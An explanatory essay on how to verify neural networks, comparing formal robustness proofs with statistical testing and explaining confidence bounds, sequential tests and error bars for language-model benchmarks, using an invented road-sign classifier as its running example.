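# Verifying Neural Networks with Designed Experiments and Test Sets

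## Testing a neural network and proving things about it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called parameters. It takes a list of numbers, such as the colour values of the pixels in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. It computes the output in layers. Each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by parameters, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a fixed rule, such as replacing negative values with zero. A training procedure sets the parameters by starting from random values and adjusting them in small steps until the outputs for a large collection of examples come close to the answers that people have supplied.

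Programmers check ordinary software partly by reading it. They learn almost nothing from reading a network's code, because it contains little beyond the multiplications and additions just described and looks much the same whether the network reads road signs or estimates the fuel in an aircraft's tanks. The networks differ in their parameters, which may number in the millions and come without explanation. In *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018) contrast networks, whose decisions are hard to follow, with the symbolic systems of traditional formal methods, whose behaviour designers specify precisely. But a network still follows a precise sequence of instructions, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out, so mathematical proofs about it are possible in principle.

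Testing every possible input is infeasible because there are too many. A colour image 30 pixels wide and 30 high has 2,700 colour values, each with 256 possible levels, so there are 256²⁷⁰⁰ possible images, or about 10⁶⁵⁰². A computer that had checked a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10³⁶. Most of the possible images look like noise, and a network's output on them doesn't matter, but there are still far too many recognisable images to test.

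### A road-sign classifier and its test data

In this invented example, a company has trained a network to read road signs from a car's camera. The network receives a colour photograph, shrunk to 30 by 30 pixels, and returns the name of a sign. The engineers run it on 10,000 photographs with known answers and count the mistakes.

The 10,000 photographs form a held-out test set, which means the engineers didn't use these labelled examples to train the network or to choose between versions of it. They fitted the parameters on other photographs, the training data, and used a third set, the validation data, to choose what training doesn't determine, such as the number of layers. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act makes similar distinctions, and defines testing data as data used for an "independent evaluation" of a system before it goes on the market. The separation matters because a network can fit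 the peculiarities of its training photographs, and because the version with the best validation score may have come first partly by luck.

Each photograph comes from an input distribution, meaning the probabilities with which different inputs occur. If the engineers sample at random from a year of camera recordings, they will often get speed limit signs in sunshine and hardly ever a mud-spattered warning sign at dusk. The failure rate is the probability that the network gives an unacceptable output on an input drawn from a stated distribution, so the same classifier has one failure rate on motorways and another in old town centres. The simplest way to estimate it requires independent draws, meaning that knowing one photograph in the sample gives no information about which others were drawn. Ten successive frames of the same sign from the same passing car are not independent, so they provide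 little more evidence than one frame.

The operating domain is the stated range of conditions in which the makers intend the system to work. In this example, it is public roads in one country, by day or at dusk, in any weather except snow. The Act's nearest term, "intended purpose", also covers the context and conditions of use. A domain specifies which conditions may occur, and a distribution adds how often they occur. Running the network on the 10,000 photographs is also a black-box test, because it uses only the network's inputs and outputs.

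### Three kinds of claim

The company might want to make any of these claims:

1. On photographs drawn the way the test photographs were, the classifier misreads fewer than 1 in 200.
2. Going from midday to dusk raises its share of misreadings by two percentage points.
3. Take this particular photograph of a stop sign and change every colour value by up to 2 levels, in any combination. The answer is always "stop".

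The engineers use a random test set to check the claim about 1 in 200. They count the failures in the sample and calculate a confidence bound, which is the limit the sample supports for the true failure rate. If next year's roads differ from those in the recordings (distribution shift), the bound no longer applies without adjustment.

Testing the claim about dusk requires a designed experiment. In ordinary recordings, dusk coincides with headlights, winter weather and commuter traffic, so comparing dusk photographs with midday ones mixes the effects of these conditions with the effect of lighting. The engineers have to vary the lighting as one factor with chosen levels and balance the other conditions across those levels.

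The stop-sign claim covers about 5²⁷⁰⁰ images, or roughly 10¹⁸⁸⁷. A test might refute the claim by finding one image that fails, but establishing it requires a proof.

A good result on one of these claims does not carry over to another. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest in which proof tools attempt the same set of problems. One benchmark uses three networks trained on German road signs, the best of which classifies 96.45% of the German test images correctly. Its designers picked three test images at random for each network and asked whether any change to the pixels, within each of five size limits, would change the classification. No tool proved the classification safe in any of the 45 resulting cases, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, found an altered image that changed it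 in 36. Nine photographs are too few to show how fragile sign readers are in general, and these networks are unusual in that nearly all their parameters are restricted to plus or minus one. But the results show that 96% accuracy does not rule out failures on images almost identical to a given photograph. Conversely, a proof about small changes to one image of a stop sign puts no useful limit on the failure rate over a year of driving.

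### What a proof offers and what it costs

Formal verification means proving that a network f has a given property for every input in a region X. Someone first has to write a specification, which consists of one formula for the region and another, ψ, for acceptable outputs. A tool then looks for a counterexample, an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) is false. If it shows that none can exist, it has proved the property. The most successful tools pass the whole region through the network at once, computing upper and lower limits on what each neuron can output. Where the limits are too loose, they split the problem into smaller cases, and the number of cases can grow very fast. For the most popular kinds of network and property the problem is NP-complete, as *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes, which means that every known method can, in the worst case, take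 time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about six image classifiers and ran out of time on 2,994 of them, spending nearly 35 days of computing without an answer. Verification also takes people's time. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, reports that it took a significant investment to train the network, derive the properties and prove them.

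The argument for proving things about a network as well as testing it is an old one in computing. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) applied it to networks under attack in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, quoting the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." A test that finds n failing inputs shows that at least n exist. A security engineer needs assurance that no more than a certain number exist, and trying inputs one at a time doesn't provide it, because an attacker can send inputs that nobody tried. A network that withstands a quick method of constructing misleading images may still fall to a slower, more thorough one.

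SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, is a black-box tool. It spreads sample points over the region and moves towards the most extreme outputs. If it finds no violation, it may report that the property holds. On a benchmark of image-generating networks with only five inputs, it found 10 of the 12 violations that the leading proof tools found, and it was penalized for two wrong answers.

The scope of this argument depends on who chooses the inputs. When an attacker chooses them, no stated distribution describes what will arrive, so a failure rate means little. When nobody chooses them with intent, a random sample gives an upper limit on the failure rate, though not on the number of failing inputs. Goodfellow and Papernot accepted this and thought testing on naturally occurring inputs was sufficient for traditional applications. Some current advocates of verification go further. *Scaling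 Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) calls standard testing "fundamentally insufficient" for driving, avionics and medical diagnosis because a test checks one input, while a proof covers all the admissible ones. This is right for claims about a whole region of inputs, but it does not show that the provable regions are the ones that matter on the road. Goodfellow and Papernot had already recognized that nobody can list in advance all the photographs around which the answer should stay the same.

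Proof tools have improved enormously since the first one, from 2010, which could handle only networks with fewer than a dozen hidden neurons. In 2026 α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those questions allowed changes to only a single pixel, and large language models have billions of parameters. Proofs also depend on the software that produces them being correct. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect result or failed to back up a claimed violation, although α,β-CROWN did so only once and solved 3,164 problems. Many tools also assume exact real-number arithmetic, while the deployed network uses rounded numbers, so a verdict very close to the boundary can change with the details of the computer's arithmetic.

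### Requirements that resist a formula

Testers also object that a proof needs a specification, and for much of what people want from a network, nobody can write one. Faster tools would not solve this problem. No one has a formula over 2,700 colour values that is true of exactly the images that show a stop sign. If the company had one, it could install the formula in the car instead of the network. Specifications therefore take a photograph with a known answer and require the same answer for every image very close to it. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) observes that research has concentrated on this property, called local robustness, and the standard language for writing specifications was originally designed for it. A richer version of the language, released in 2026, can express properties that involve several networks at once, but it still gives no way to define which images show a stop sign.

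The gap is easier to see in another of the competition's benchmarks, which uses small text classifiers that detect, for instance, whether a user is asking a chatbot if it is human. The benchmark's designers turned each sentence and reworded versions of it into lists of 30 numbers, then drew the smallest box containing the results. Tools had to prove or refute that every point in the box gets the same classification. The two leading tools settled all 1,080 cases, proving the property in 418 and refuting it in 662. But a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence, and a rewording that the designers did not think of may lie outside the box.

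Other requirements are statistical. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) point out that designers often claim only that a system behaves properly with high probability. Because training involves chance, they expect some inputs to fail, and they ask how many. Their tool estimates the number of failing inputs in a region to within a chosen margin. It solved 97.1% of 1,056 such problems within a 24-hour limit, on networks with at most about 51,000 parameters. This is a kind of proof about frequency, but it gives every input in the region equal weight, while a car's camera receives some inputs more often than others.

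Even where proofs succeed, conclusions about new inputs tend to rely on sampling. One of the six classifiers in the 60,000-question trial gave the right answer on 83.54% of its 10,000 test images. For 66.04% of the 10,000, α,β-CROWN proved that the answer was right and that no alteration within the set limit would change it. Each of those 6,604 proofs holds only for its own image, so anyone who applies the 66.04% figure to new images is relying on the test set as a sample.

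Aviation engineers faced the choice between complete coverage and sampling two decades ago. An early patent on aircraft fuel gauging, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, describes how to test a network over the entire input range of the look-up table it replaces. The method suits a network with few inputs. Zakrzewski (2004), in *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*, calculated how the number of test points grows with more inputs. Dividing the range of each of n inputs into N intervals gives a grid of (N + 1)ⁿ test points. With N = 20, five inputs give 4.08 million points. Ten inputs give 1.67 × 10¹³ points, which would take just under ten days to test at 20 million evaluations a second. Twenty inputs would take more than 400 billion years.

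Zakrzewski proposed drawing the test points at random instead. The number of points needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of inputs, so a network with 2,700 inputs needs no more points than a network with five. Zakrzewski wanted to show that no input fails, but conceded that random sampling cannot show this with certainty. It can support the weaker conclusion that a randomly drawn input is very unlikely to fail. That conclusion also requires specifying the distribution from which inputs are drawn. Zakrzewski acknowledged that this might look like a weakness, but replied that the reliability calculations behind aircraft certification need similar assumptions.

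## What a held-out test set shows about the failure rate

Suppose the road-sign network misreads 120 of the 10,000 held-out photographs. Its observed failure rate is 1.2%, but another 10,000 photographs from the same recordings would probably give a slightly different count. The company wants to know the true failure rate, p, and the count can only narrow it to a range of plausible values.

### From a count to a limit

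The engineers have fixed the network's parameters, so each photograph either makes it fail or doesn't. A random draw is then like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "failure" with probability p. Because the draws are independent, their probabilities multiply, and any particular sequence of k failures and n − k correct answers has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. There are C(n, k) such sequences, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The number of failures K therefore follows the binomial distribution:

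P(K = k) = C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The engineers find an upper limit by trying candidate values of p. If p were 2%, they would expect about 200 failures, and a count of 120 or fewer would be almost impossible. The upper limit is 1.43%, the largest p for which a count of 120 or fewer has a probability of at least 2.5%. The lower limit is 1.00%, the smallest p for which a count of 120 or more has at least that probability. Statisticians call the range between these limits the exact or Clopper-Pearson interval.

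This procedure captures the true rate p in at least 95% of samples. The upper limit falls below p only when the count is so low that, if the rate is p, a count that low or lower has a probability under 2.5%. The upper limit is therefore too low in fewer than 2.5% of samples, and by the same reasoning the lower limit is too high in fewer than 2.5%.

The company had hoped to claim a failure rate below 1 in 200, or 0.5%. The data contradict that claim, because the lower limit on the failure rate is 1.00%. To support the claim with 95% confidence, using a one-sided upper limit, the engineers would have needed 38 or fewer failures in the 10,000 photographs.

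### Hoeffding's inequality and the size of the network

A simpler bound needs only a pocket calculator. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the observed rate misses the true one by ε or more:

P(|K/n − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the permitted probability of error, gives ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). With δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, ε is 0.0136, so the limits are 1.2% plus or minus 1.36 percentage points. The upper limit is 2.56%, and the lower limit is below zero.

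The exact interval is much narrower because its width reflects how little the count varies when failures are rare. The standard deviation of the observed rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.5 points when p is 50% but only 0.11 points when p is 1.2%. Hoeffding's formula gives the same width whatever the observed rate, so the interval has to be wide enough for a p of 50%.

Hoeffding's inequality loses precision in the last step of its proof. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) first shows that, if the true rate is p, the probability of observing a rate of q or lower is at most e^(−n·KL). Here KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which measures how far apart q and p are. Applied in both directions to the 120 failures, this bound puts the true rate between 0.93% and 1.52%, fairly close to the exact answer. The last step replaces KL with the smaller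 quantity 2(q − p)². The two almost agree near 50%, but at q = 1.2% and p = 1.52% KL is 18 times as large. The loss is modest for a moderate failure rate. With 38 errors in 100 and 90% confidence, Langford obtains 30% to 47% by the exact method and 26% to 50% by Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality also holds for averages of any scores between 0 and 1, such as marks with partial credit.

Neither method depends on the number of parameters or how the network was trained, because the network affects the count only through p. Langford states that the exact bound holds for every classifier and every input distribution, and describes a game in which a learner must commit to a classifier before a verifier draws the test examples.

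A guarantee based on training examples is harder to obtain, because it has to cover every classifier that the training might have produced. In its simplest form, it adds the logarithm of the number of possible classifiers to ln(1/δ). A network with a million 32-bit parameters has up to 2^32,000,000 possible versions. With 10,000 training photographs, the resulting upper limit on its failure rate is more than 3,000%, which is useless. Tighter methods exist. Fresh photographs avoid the problem, but the engineers then can't use those 10,000 examples for training.

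### The usual shortcut

Many published error bars come from neither method. They are calculated by assuming that the observed rate follows a bell curve and taking K/n ± 1.96 standard deviations, estimated from the sample. For 120 failures in 10,000, this gives 0.99% to 1.41%, which is fine. With no failures, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the interval shrinks to 0% alone, even though the test hasn't proved that the network never fails.

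In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of language models with known success rates. At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which contains every rate p within 1.96 standard deviations of the observed rate, where the standard deviation is calculated from p. They consider the Clopper-Pearson interval too wide in practice.

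*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports a larger gap for smaller tests. With 15 pass-or-fail items, intervals from a close variant of the shortcut contained the true rate 72% of the time, against 96% for Wilson. But Wilson's coverage dropped to 91% in its worst setting. Clopper-Pearson's coverage never drops below 95% when its assumptions hold, so its wider intervals are worth accepting when someone needs a safety limit.

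### When the test finds no failures

If the network reads all n photographs correctly, the exact calculation becomes very short. A network with failure rate p gets through n draws without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 10,000 trials with no failures, this gives 0.03%. The approximation is a little too high for small samples. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which describes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports no false alarms over 20 components and an exact limit of 13.9%, while the rule of three gives 15%.

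To plan a test, the engineers solve for n instead: n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up. For a limit of 0.1%, this is 2.9957/0.0010005, which rounds up to 2,995 trials without a failure. With 2,994 trials, a network that fails once in 1,000 inputs would still have slightly more than a 5% chance of passing them all. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, lists the same figure, along with 299 trials for a limit of 1% and 29 for 10%. If the engineers allow one failure, they need 4,742 trials to establish the 0.1% limit, and if they allow two, they need 6,294.

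The required number of trials grows in proportion to 1/p, so a limit ten times lower requires ten times as many. Hoeffding's inequality gives n = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), which grows a hundredfold when the margin ε shrinks to a tenth. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) uses both kinds of formula to check whether a small network's output stays within a given region with probability 99.9%. An inequality with the same exponent as Hoeffding's required 3,800,452 samples at a margin of 0.001 and 99.9% confidence. A method that only bounds how often new outputs will exceed the largest one in the sample required 12,510. If the engineers fix the region in advance and see no violation, the zero-failure formula requires 6,905.

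Language-model developers often report clean results on much smaller tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines safety tests in which people send a model harmful requests and count the harmful replies. AdvBench, a public collection, has 520 requests. If these were independent draws from real use, a clean result would put an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate, and a model that fails once in 1,000 requests would pass 59% of the time.

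Kaur also measures evidence by a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. A clean result on 520 requests is 0.77 times as probable at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 as at 1 in 2,000, so it hardly helps to tell the two rates apart. Clean results are much more informative about common failures. A run of 138 clean trials is enough to halve the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5%.

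### What 95% confidence means

The 95% confidence level for the interval from 1.00% to 1.43% describes the procedure used to calculate it. If many teams each drew a fresh sample and calculated an interval, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true failure rate. Any one interval either contains that rate or doesn't, so the 95% is not the probability that this network's failure rate lies between 1.00% and 1.43%. Bowyer and colleagues point out that reading it this way is a common mistake.

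The distinction can matter a great deal. In a group of 100 networks, for example, 95 might fail on 1% of inputs and the other five on one input in 100,000. Each network is tested on 299 photographs and passes if it makes no mistakes. About five of the 95 poor networks pass by luck, and all five good ones almost certainly pass too. Although the test worked as designed, about half of the networks certified with 95% confidence to have a failure rate below 1% actually fail on 1% of inputs.

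To calculate the probability that a particular network is good, the engineers need a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates before the test. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely before the test, 2,994 trials without a failure give a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.1%. This is almost the same number of trials as before, but the conclusion depends on the prior, and the example of the 100 imaginary networks shows how much a different prior can change the result.

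### Passing, failing and stopping early

A company deciding whether to release a network can mistakenly reject a good one or accept a bad one. Factory inspectors have long designed tests to account for both mistakes. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on inspection, describes plans that specify a sample size n and a largest acceptable number of failures c. It gives common values of 5% for α, the probability of the first mistake, and 10% for β, the probability of the second.

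Suppose that a failure rate of 0.1% is good and 1% is unacceptable. A test that requires no failures on 299 photographs accepts the unacceptable network less than 5% of the time, but it rejects the good one 26% of the time. Testing 628 photographs and allowing up to two failures still accepts the unacceptable network just under 5% of the time, and it rejects the good one less than 3% of the time.

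Testers can avoid many of these trials by checking results as they arrive. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced the sequential probability ratio test, which stops as soon as the evidence clearly favours one hypothesis. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies it to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. In one example, testers want to distinguish an agent that passes 90% of trials from one that has dropped to 80%, with α = 5% and β = 10%.

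They track the likelihood ratio of the 80% hypothesis to the 90% hypothesis, starting at 1. Each pass multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, or 2. They reject the agent if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α = 18, and accept it if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), about 0.105. Twenty straight passes are enough to accept the agent, and five straight failures are enough to reject it. Each failure takes about six more passes to offset.

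The threshold of 18 limits the probability of rejecting the 90% agent to about 5.6%, or 1/18. Every sequence of results that ends in rejection is at least 18 times as probable for the 80% agent as for the 90% agent. The total probability of rejecting the 90% agent is therefore at most one eighteenth of the probability of rejecting the 80% agent, which can't exceed 1.

A fixed-size test would need about 109 trials here. The sequential test needs about 52 on average if the agent is good, according to *AgentAssay*, and Wald's formula gives about 54 if the agent's performance has dropped. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error probabilities this low needs fewer trials on average under either hypothesis. ISO (2006), the international standards body, gives the smaller average sample as the main advantage of sequential plans, and recommends them where ordinary plans would need prohibitively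 large samples. The proof covers only the two chosen pass rates. If the agent really passes about 85% of trials, the average rises to about 80, and a single run can last much longer.

Stopping a test early is safe only under a rule designed for it. Suppose a team requires 299 trials without a failure and starts again with new photographs after any failure. A network with a 1% failure rate has a 5% chance of passing on a single attempt, but a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, warn that looking at the data before the test ends invalidates the guarantees of fixed-size tests in general, and offer a way to convert them into tests that allow early stopping.

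*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses another method, based on betting. Its guarantee holds no matter when the testers choose to stop. A tester starts with one unit of money and bets, at fair odds, against the hypothesis that the failure rate is at least 1%. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the money ever grows twentyfold is at most 1 in 20. A tester who stakes everything on a pass each time reaches that target after 299 trials without a failure, the same number as in the zero-failure formula, but loses everything if a single trial fails. A more cautious tester, who bets as if the failure rate were 0.2%, needs 373 trials without a failure, but can recover from each failure with about 200 more passes.

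Rules that stop testing when an estimate looks settled can also stop too early when the event is rare. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task on 1% of attempts has a 61% chance of showing no success in its first 50 attempts. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a stopping rule for language-model tests that is stricter for this reason when the estimated success rate is below 1%. In that range, the rule treats the remaining uncertainty as five times larger than calculated.

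### Individual inputs and rare failures

A limit on the failure rate gives no assurance about any single untested input. Pham, Li and Sun (2020), in *SOCRATES*, ran Wald's test on a network for avoiding aircraft collisions, which should never give a particular output for inputs within specified ranges. After 300 random inputs, they accepted that the network complies with probability at least 95.5%, with both of the test's error rates set at 5%. They then searched for a violation and found one in less than a second.

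The search found violations of this requirement in 28 of the 36 networks it tried. Wald's test accepted all 36 when the required compliance was around 95%, but only 14 when it was around 99%. These results are consistent because some of the networks evidently fail on a few percent of the permitted inputs, so they pass the test at the lower level even though a search can easily find violations.

Failures can also be too rare for random sampling to reveal. If all the failing inputs together have a probability of one in a million, 10,000 random draws will miss every one of them with probability (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 99%. Estimating failure rates that low requires methods other than counting failures in a random sample.

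The engineers also can't tell from the overall count how failures are distributed among the inputs. The 120 misreadings might be scattered across all kinds of sign, or the network might misread every example of one sign that makes up 1.2% of the recordings. The interval is the same in both cases, but the second network is much more dangerous at junctions with that sign. The engineers can calculate a separate limit for each sign, but each limit is then based on a smaller sample. If the network reads all 50 photographs of a rare warning sign correctly, the upper limit on its failure rate for that sign is 5.8%. If the engineers want 20 such limits to all hold at once with 95% confidence, they can allow each an error probability of 0.25%, which raises the limit for that sign to 11.3%.

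### Assumptions behind the bound

The limits on the failure rate depend on four assumptions:

1. The network is fixed before anyone looks at the test results. If the engineers retrain it or choose among versions using those results, the count no longer comes from a single coin with a fixed bias.
2. The draws are independent. Several questions about one passage of text, like successive frames from one car, are not.
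3. The test inputs come from the distribution that the claim is about. Pham and colleagues drew values at random from the permitted ranges, so their result concerns those random values and would apply to real flights only if aircraft met the same mixture of situations.
4. The scoring is correct. Wrong labels can turn good answers into failures or hide real ones.

Langford combines the sampling assumptions into one, that examples come independently from the stated distribution, and calls it the only unverifiable assumption in the theory. In the tutorial's rain forecast example, successive days aren't quite independent, but well-separated days come reasonably close. The engineers have to judge from how they collected their recordings whether their examples are close enough to independent, because 120 failures in 10,000 give the same interval whether the photographs came from 10,000 separate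 journeys or from 50.

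## Repeated runs, related questions and wrong answer keys

The road-sign network always gives the same answer to the same photograph, but a language model's answers to the same question usually vary, because it builds each answer one piece at a time and picks each piece at random from the likely candidates. It may solve a physics problem in one run and get it wrong in the next. Testers therefore often ask each question several times. Scores on the same question are not independent, because they all depend on how hard that question is.

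GPQA Diamond, a popular test of graduate-level science, has 198 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. Suppose a model answers each question ten times and gets 80% of the 1,980 answers right. If the testers treat the answers as 1,980 independent tosses of a coin, they get a standard error, which is the standard deviation of the score over repetitions of the test, of 0.9 percentage points. This is too large if the testers would repeat the test with the same 198 questions, and much too small if they would write new ones.

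### The same questions or new ones

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, as report AI 800-3. It gives separate names to what the two kinds of repetition measure. Benchmark accuracy is the share of right answers a model would give, in the long run, to the questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is the share it would give to all the questions that might have been in the test, and equals 1 minus the failure rate on that wider population.

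To calculate the standard errors, the testers split the variation in scores into two parts. Each question has its own probability of a right answer, and the between-question variance B measures how much these probabilities differ. The within-question variance W is the average variance of a single answer when the question stays the same. With n questions and k runs of each, the variance of the average score is

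(B + W/k)/n

Averaging k answers to one question divides W by k but leaves B alone, because all k answers share that question's difficulty. For right-or-wrong answers, B and W add up to p(1 − p), where p is the generalized accuracy, as follows from the formula in *Beyond the Singular* (2025). At 80% accuracy the total is 0.16. If B is 0.10 and W is 0.06, the standard errors in percentage points are:

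| Runs per question | New questions of the same kind | The same 198 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.55 |
| Unlimited | 2.2 | 0 |

Ten times as much computing lowers the error for new questions by only half a point, and adding runs can never bring it below 2.2 points. For the fixed benchmark, B drops out, so the variance is W/(kn) and keeps shrinking as runs are added.

Benchmark accuracy is enough when the model only has to answer the questions on the list. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions. Any claim about untested questions needs both generalized accuracy and the assumption that the test questions are a random sample of a larger population. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes this population as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. The road-sign engineers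 can at least sample from real recordings, whereas experts usually write a benchmark's questions one by one, and nobody has a list of the questions they might have written.

Some testers run the whole benchmark five times and report the spread of the five scores. Wang objects that this spread reflects only the variation within questions, and it is a poor estimate even of that. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions with five runs each, an estimate based on the spread of answers to each question had about one five-hundredth of the variance of an estimate based on the five scores.

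Miller advises against reducing W by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into its choices. At temperature zero the model always gives its most probable answer, so W disappears, but B can grow. In Miller's example, the probability of a right answer to a true-or-false question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. At temperature zero, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every probability below it becomes 0, which raises B to 1/4. Repeated runs could have removed W, but they can't remove the extra B. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score, which rises from 67% to 75% if the probabilities are instead spread evenly from 1/3 to 1.

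### Mixed models

Keller and colleagues also tried a more ambitious method, the generalized linear mixed model, on results from 22 language models. They used the benchmarks GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (which has questions in many languages).

The input is a list of answers, each with the name of the language model, the question, and whether the answer was right. A common form of mixed model for such data is

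ln(P/(1 − P)) = a + b

where P is the probability of a right answer, a is the language model's capability and b is the easiness of the question. The logarithm on the left can take any value, so a and b can too, while P stays between 0 and 1. A model with a = 1.5 has an 82% chance on an average question, where b = 0, and a 38% chance on a harder one with b = −2. The method is called "mixed" because it treats a as a fixed unknown for each language model and b as a random draw from a bell curve. Software estimates the capabilities and the width of the curve from the answers. Averaging P over the whole curve, instead of over the questions in the test, gives the generalized accuracy.

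On GPQA Diamond, this method produced similar accuracies to plain averaging but narrower intervals, according to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work. The question difficulties also showed that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the difficulty for the models.

The mixed model also estimates how much scores vary between runs of the same question and how much they vary between questions. The tested models scored about 83% on average on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables and one about the validity of arguments. On the table task, their scores varied less between runs but more between questions. Extra runs would therefore improve precision more on the argument task than on the table task, for which a tester should write more questions.

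The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions. In the simple form above, these are that question difficulties follow a bell curve, that a hard question is harder for every language model by the same amount on the logarithmic scale, and that answers are independent once the language model and question are given. A batch of nearly impossible questions would break the first assumption. NIST notes that mixed models provide some ways to check their assumptions, and its favourable assessment covers only well-specified mixed models.

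Mixed models are standard in other fields. Mobility Engineering's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains that defence testers use them to allow for day-to-day differences in a system's performance, so that they can generalize beyond the few days of a trial. The models can also estimate the effects of conditions that the testers vary deliberately, such as lighting.

### Questions that come in groups

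Ten questions about one passage of text tend to succeed or fail together, because a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Suppose that questions come in groups of m, that each score has variance v, and that any two scores in a group have correlation r. The total for one group then has variance mv + m(m − 1)rv. The first term is what m independent questions would give, so grouping multiplies the variance by

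1 + (m − 1)r

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, and 1,000 questions are worth only about 270 independent ones.

Real benchmarks can be this bad or worse. MGSM consists of 250 arithmetic problems, each in ten languages. For one of Anthropic's models, Miller found that treating the ten versions of each problem as a group raised the standard error by a factor of 1.88, so the 2,500 questions gave only as much precision as about 700 independent ones. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the factor was 3.05, equivalent to having about 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, the factor was only 1.10.

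Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. If the road-sign engineers took their 10,000 photographs from 50 journeys, with 200 from each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor would be almost 11. The range for the failure rate would widen from 1.0–1.4% to roughly 0.5–1.9%.

The engineers don't need to know r or have equal groups. In Miller's method, they subtract the average score from each score and add up the results within each group. They then square the group totals, add the squares, take the square root and divide by n. Alternatively, they can draw whole groups at random, with replacement, many times and measure how much the average varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the second method on questions asked in several wordings, and draws whole questions instead of single wordings. It also cites a finding by Messing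 that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

Both methods need a reasonable number of groups. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small tests with grouped questions and found that group-adjusted intervals still contained the true accuracy too rarely. Only the intervals from a Bayesian method, which models how accuracy varies between groups, contained it as often as intended at every sample size. The simulation favoured this method because the data came from the same kind of model that the method assumes. But when they changed how the true accuracies were generated, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones.

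### Comparing two models on the same test

Testing two models on the same questions makes them easier to compare. Suppose the new version of the road-sign company's network misreads 100 of the 10,000 photographs, and the old version misreads 120. If the two counts came from separate samples, the variances would add, and the 95% interval for the improvement would run from −0.09 to 0.49 percentage points, so the company couldn't rule out that the new version is worse.

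But both versions read the same photographs. If they share 90 mistakes, the old version alone fails on 30 photographs and the new one alone on 10. Only these 40 photographs help to decide which version is better. With b failures by the old version alone and c by the new version alone, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

This comes to 0.063 points, less than half the figure for separate samples, and the interval runs from 0.08 to 0.32. An exact check treats the 40 disagreements as tosses of a fair coin. Forty tosses would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 10 about once in 450 attempts.

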